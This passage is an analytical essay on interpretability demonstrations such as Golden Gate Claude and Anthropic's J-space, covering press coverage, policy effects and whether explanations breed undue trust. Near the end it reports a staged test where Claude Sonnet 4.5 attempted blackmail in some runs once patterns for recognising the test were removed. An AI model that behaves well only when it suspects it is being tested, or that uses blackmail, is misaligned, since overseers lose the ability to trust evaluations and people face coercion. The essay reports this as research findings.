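Here h is the model's list of activations, f is the feature's current activation, c is the value the researchers choose and d is the feature's direction. Suppose the feature never rises above 5 in ordinary text and is 0 when someone asks for a pretzel recipe. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum, which would make c 50. Claude would then process the recipe request with a much stronger bridge signal than any real text about the bridge produces.

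The model gave funny answers. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and when asked what it imagined it looked like, it described the bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). When Willison asked for chocolate-covered pretzels, it gave a recipe whose first ingredient was a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Anthropic took the model down after 24 hours. A week later, an Anthropic researcher explained the experiment on the technology podcast Hard Fork. The episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability* (2024), billed the experiment as a major breakthrough.

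Anthropic stressed that it had not given Golden Gate Claude a hidden instruction or trained it further. Users had to take the company's word for this, because a hidden instruction to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge would have produced many similar replies. Anyone who amplifies a feature in an open-weight model can rule out a hidden instruction for themselves.

The demonstration made a causal effect easy to see, but it showed less about what the feature normally does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, a typical passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The post compares labeling the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". This matters because Anthropic suggested that the same technique could adjust features related to deception or dangerous code. A feature that clearly represents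 deception at an extreme setting may be a poor guide to deception at ordinary ones. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

### Trying the method on new prompts

Neuronpedia gives visitors more control. They can test whether their own sentences activate a feature, or steer an open-weight model and compare its answers with and without steering. Each feature's page also shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

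When Anthropic announced the J-space on 6 July 2026, it released a video, and visitors to Neuronpedia could use the J-lens to list the words an open-weight model was poised to say. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes one of the company's examples, in which Claude copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the readout included "bridge" and "California".

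| Demonstration | Model | What visitors could do | What Anthropic chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Claude 3 Sonnet | Ask it anything for a day | The feature and its strength |
| J-space readouts from Claude | Claude | Browse finished examples | The prompts |
| J-lens on Neuronpedia | Open-weight models | Enter their own prompts | The method |

People soon used the public version to ask models about their desires. thezvi collects several attempts in *No Space Like J-Space*. In one, Qwen answered "Help" when a user asked what it wanted most in the world. Questions about its favourite sport produced sexual words in the readout. These results don't reveal hidden wishes, because the lens averages effects over many texts, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that some readouts make no sense to anyone.

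The selected examples from Claude can also make the method look more reliable than it is. The France-to-China edit worked on all four questions, but *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that swaps of this kind gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials in the paper's systematic test. The method failed in 60 per cent of trials at ordinary strength, and doubling the strength raised the number of successes only to 101.

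### What governments were asked to do

In April 2025 Dario Amodei used Golden Gate Claude as an illustration in an essay that also addressed governments. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He didn't want governments to require tests of models' internals, because nobody yet knew what such a law should demand. He also wanted controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and democracies could use part of that time to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. In the relative-speed calculation, this would lengthen Tc, the time until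 dangerous capabilities, rather than shorten Ts, the time until interpretability is good enough.

Amodei had long supported export controls, and he described all his proposals as good ideas in their own right. The essay therefore shows how a demonstration can help someone explain a policy, but it is not evidence that the demonstration led anyone to adopt one.

Three months later, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan did not rely on any particular interpretability finding, and Amodei had not asked governments for a research programme. During the consultation on the plan, Bau, McGrath and colleagues had asked the government to support interpretability, but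 theirs was one of more than 10,000 comments. DARPA had also run a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, before any of these demonstrations. Finding out what the 2025 recommendation achieved would require tracing funding to particular projects and comparing them with what the agencies already planned to fund.

California came closer to Amodei's first request in September 2025, when its governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that a state expert group had already discussed similar ideas, so it would be hard to credit the essay with the law.

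Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories commit to giving some independent evaluators access to a model's written chain of thought after release. The code also lists transparency into that reasoning as an emerging safety measure. These provisions concern text the model writes, which can differ from what its activations represent. They give evaluators useful evidence, but they aren't a response to the Golden Gate Claude demonstration.

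The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites interpretability research as part of a review of the scientific literature by more than 100 experts. It is meant to inform governments and doesn't recommend particular policies. A citation in it is good evidence that a published result reached people who advise governments, but little evidence of whether any government changed its plans.

### From workspace to consciousness

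The J-space announcement reached a wide audience, partly because of its link to consciousness. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that Claude has a small set of internal patterns it can report, deliberately call up and reason with, while most of its computation runs without them. Philosophers call this kind of availability access consciousness. The paper takes no position on the disputed question of whether access consciousness implies phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience. It also doesn't claim that Claude has the full architecture that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. For instance, Claude has no clearly separate specialist processors and no loops within a single pass through its layers.

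Some headlines went much further. Boykey Sidley (2026) announced in the newspaper column *Crossed Wires* that "a ghost in the machine finally emerges". 智东西 (2026) said in the headline *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* that Anthropic had found Claude had "grown" consciousness. At one point, the article also got the basic finding backwards, describing the J-space as where the automatic computation happens.

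Errors ran in the other direction too. 量子位's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* had a similar headline, but its summary said the company considered real AI consciousness to be far off. Anthropic had written that it was unclear whether any experiment could settle the question. Axios was more careful, saying near the top that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything. It also counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. These few articles can't show how often the press got the story wrong.

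Journalists took some of the dramatic language from Anthropic. The quotation in the Tom's Guide headline *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* came from the company's video. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the experiments, define being conscious of something as its entry into a workspace. Under that definition, a headline about consciousness distorts the research less than it would under most others.

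Robert Long, who studies possible AI consciousness at Eleos AI Research, was one of the commentators Anthropic invited. He praised the paper but criticised the publicity. thezvi quotes his complaint that the company presented the mystery of subjective experience as the main limitation, when most objections concerned what the experiments showed about Claude's computation. Long and the other commentators accepted that some of Claude's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They were less sure that these form a single connected stream, and even less sure that the stream is a global workspace. People who read only that science can't prove Claude has feelings might wrongly conclude that everything else was settled.

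### Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar point in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Suppose a researcher predicts that Claude is conscious of "spider" because the J-lens shows it is ready to say "spider", then asks Claude, which says "spider". The prediction and the evidence both come from the same disposition to report, so they are almost certain to match. Hoel argues that a theory of consciousness built this way is trivial because nothing could refute it.

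I think the objection is stronger against treating the J-space as evidence of consciousness than against the finding about computation.

The claim that Claude needs these patterns for multi-step reasoning but not for fluent writing could have failed its tests. The same claim did fail when the developer of JLence tested it on Gemma.

Hoel's other criticism concerns the paper's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers divide sharply into early, workspace and output stages, though the paper describes the boundary between the last two as "somewhat post-hoc". Someone outside Anthropic ran the public code on a range of open-weight models and found no such sharp division. Hoel treats this as an early result and not an exact replication. He also has a stake in the argument, since he is working on ways to replace current theories of consciousness, but anyone can rerun the analysis.

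### Whether explanations create too much trust

If seeing inside a model helps people judge it, they should trust it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Experiments on simpler kinds of explanation suggest this often doesn't happen.

In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people who answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and an explanation raises users' acceptance of both right and wrong answers from 70 to 80 per cent. Users then accept 56 right answers instead of 49, but also 24 wrong ones instead of 21, so they trust the model more but are no better at telling when it is right. In the study, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

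Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2023. People solved mazes with an AI's advice, and in hard mazes an explanation made them less likely to accept bad advice. Checking a highlighted route takes much less effort than solving the maze, so the explanation gave people an easy way to catch mistakes.

Two studies from 2021 were less favourable. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much information.

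Comparisons with the brain may add another difficulty. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations of human behaviour more satisfying to non-experts. Pictures of brains seem to matter much less, since Robert Michael and colleagues found that they had little or no effect across ten experiments in 2013.

None of these experiments used activation readouts or steering, so they are only indirect evidence about Neuronpedia or Golden Gate Claude. The maze study suggests that the most helpful demonstrations would make a company's claims easy to check. A list of words such as "secretly" and "fraud" next to an ordinary piece of code is vivid, but non-specialists cannot easily tell from it whether the lens is right.

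### Scrutiny and promotion

Demonstrations let outsiders question a company's account, and they can also publicise bad news. In one J-space experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged test. After researchers removed internal patterns linked to recognising the test, it attempted blackmail in 13, or about 7 per cent, as thezvi reports. The model's good behaviour in the original test therefore depended partly on its suspicion that the situation was fake, and any reader can see why that matters for other safety tests.

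虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) argues that the consciousness story drew attention away from this finding, and that an apparent inner life is a useful selling point because no benchmark can refute it. The article also overstates the finding by describing the blackmail as a simple result of the edit, when the model still refused in most runs. Hoel likewise suspects that talk of consciousness helps a company attract staff and attached customers. Both accounts of the commercial benefit are plausible, but neither includes evidence about sales, recruitment or the company's intentions.

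A company can use a demonstration as promotion without saying anything false, by choosing the most charming feature and the cleanest example. One remedy would be to publish a random sample of trials alongside the chosen example, so that visitors can see how often the country swaps fail. Another is to let visitors choose their own cases, as they can with open-weight models.

There is little evidence that public demonstrations influence policy. A policy may follow a demonstration without being caused by it. Earlier drafts of the policy, meeting records and interviews with the officials who wrote it could show whether the demonstration influenced it, but researchers would still need to separate that influence from the effects of lobbying, news about AI failures and the growing importance of AI.

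The effect on public understanding would be easier to measure. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a demonstration, read a plain description of the same result or see neither, then ask them to judge a mixture of true and false claims about the model. The demonstration would have taught people something if it raised belief in the true claims from 50 to 65 per cent and left belief in the false ones unchanged, but if belief in both rose to 65 per cent, it would only have made people more inclined to believe claims about the model, whether true or false.
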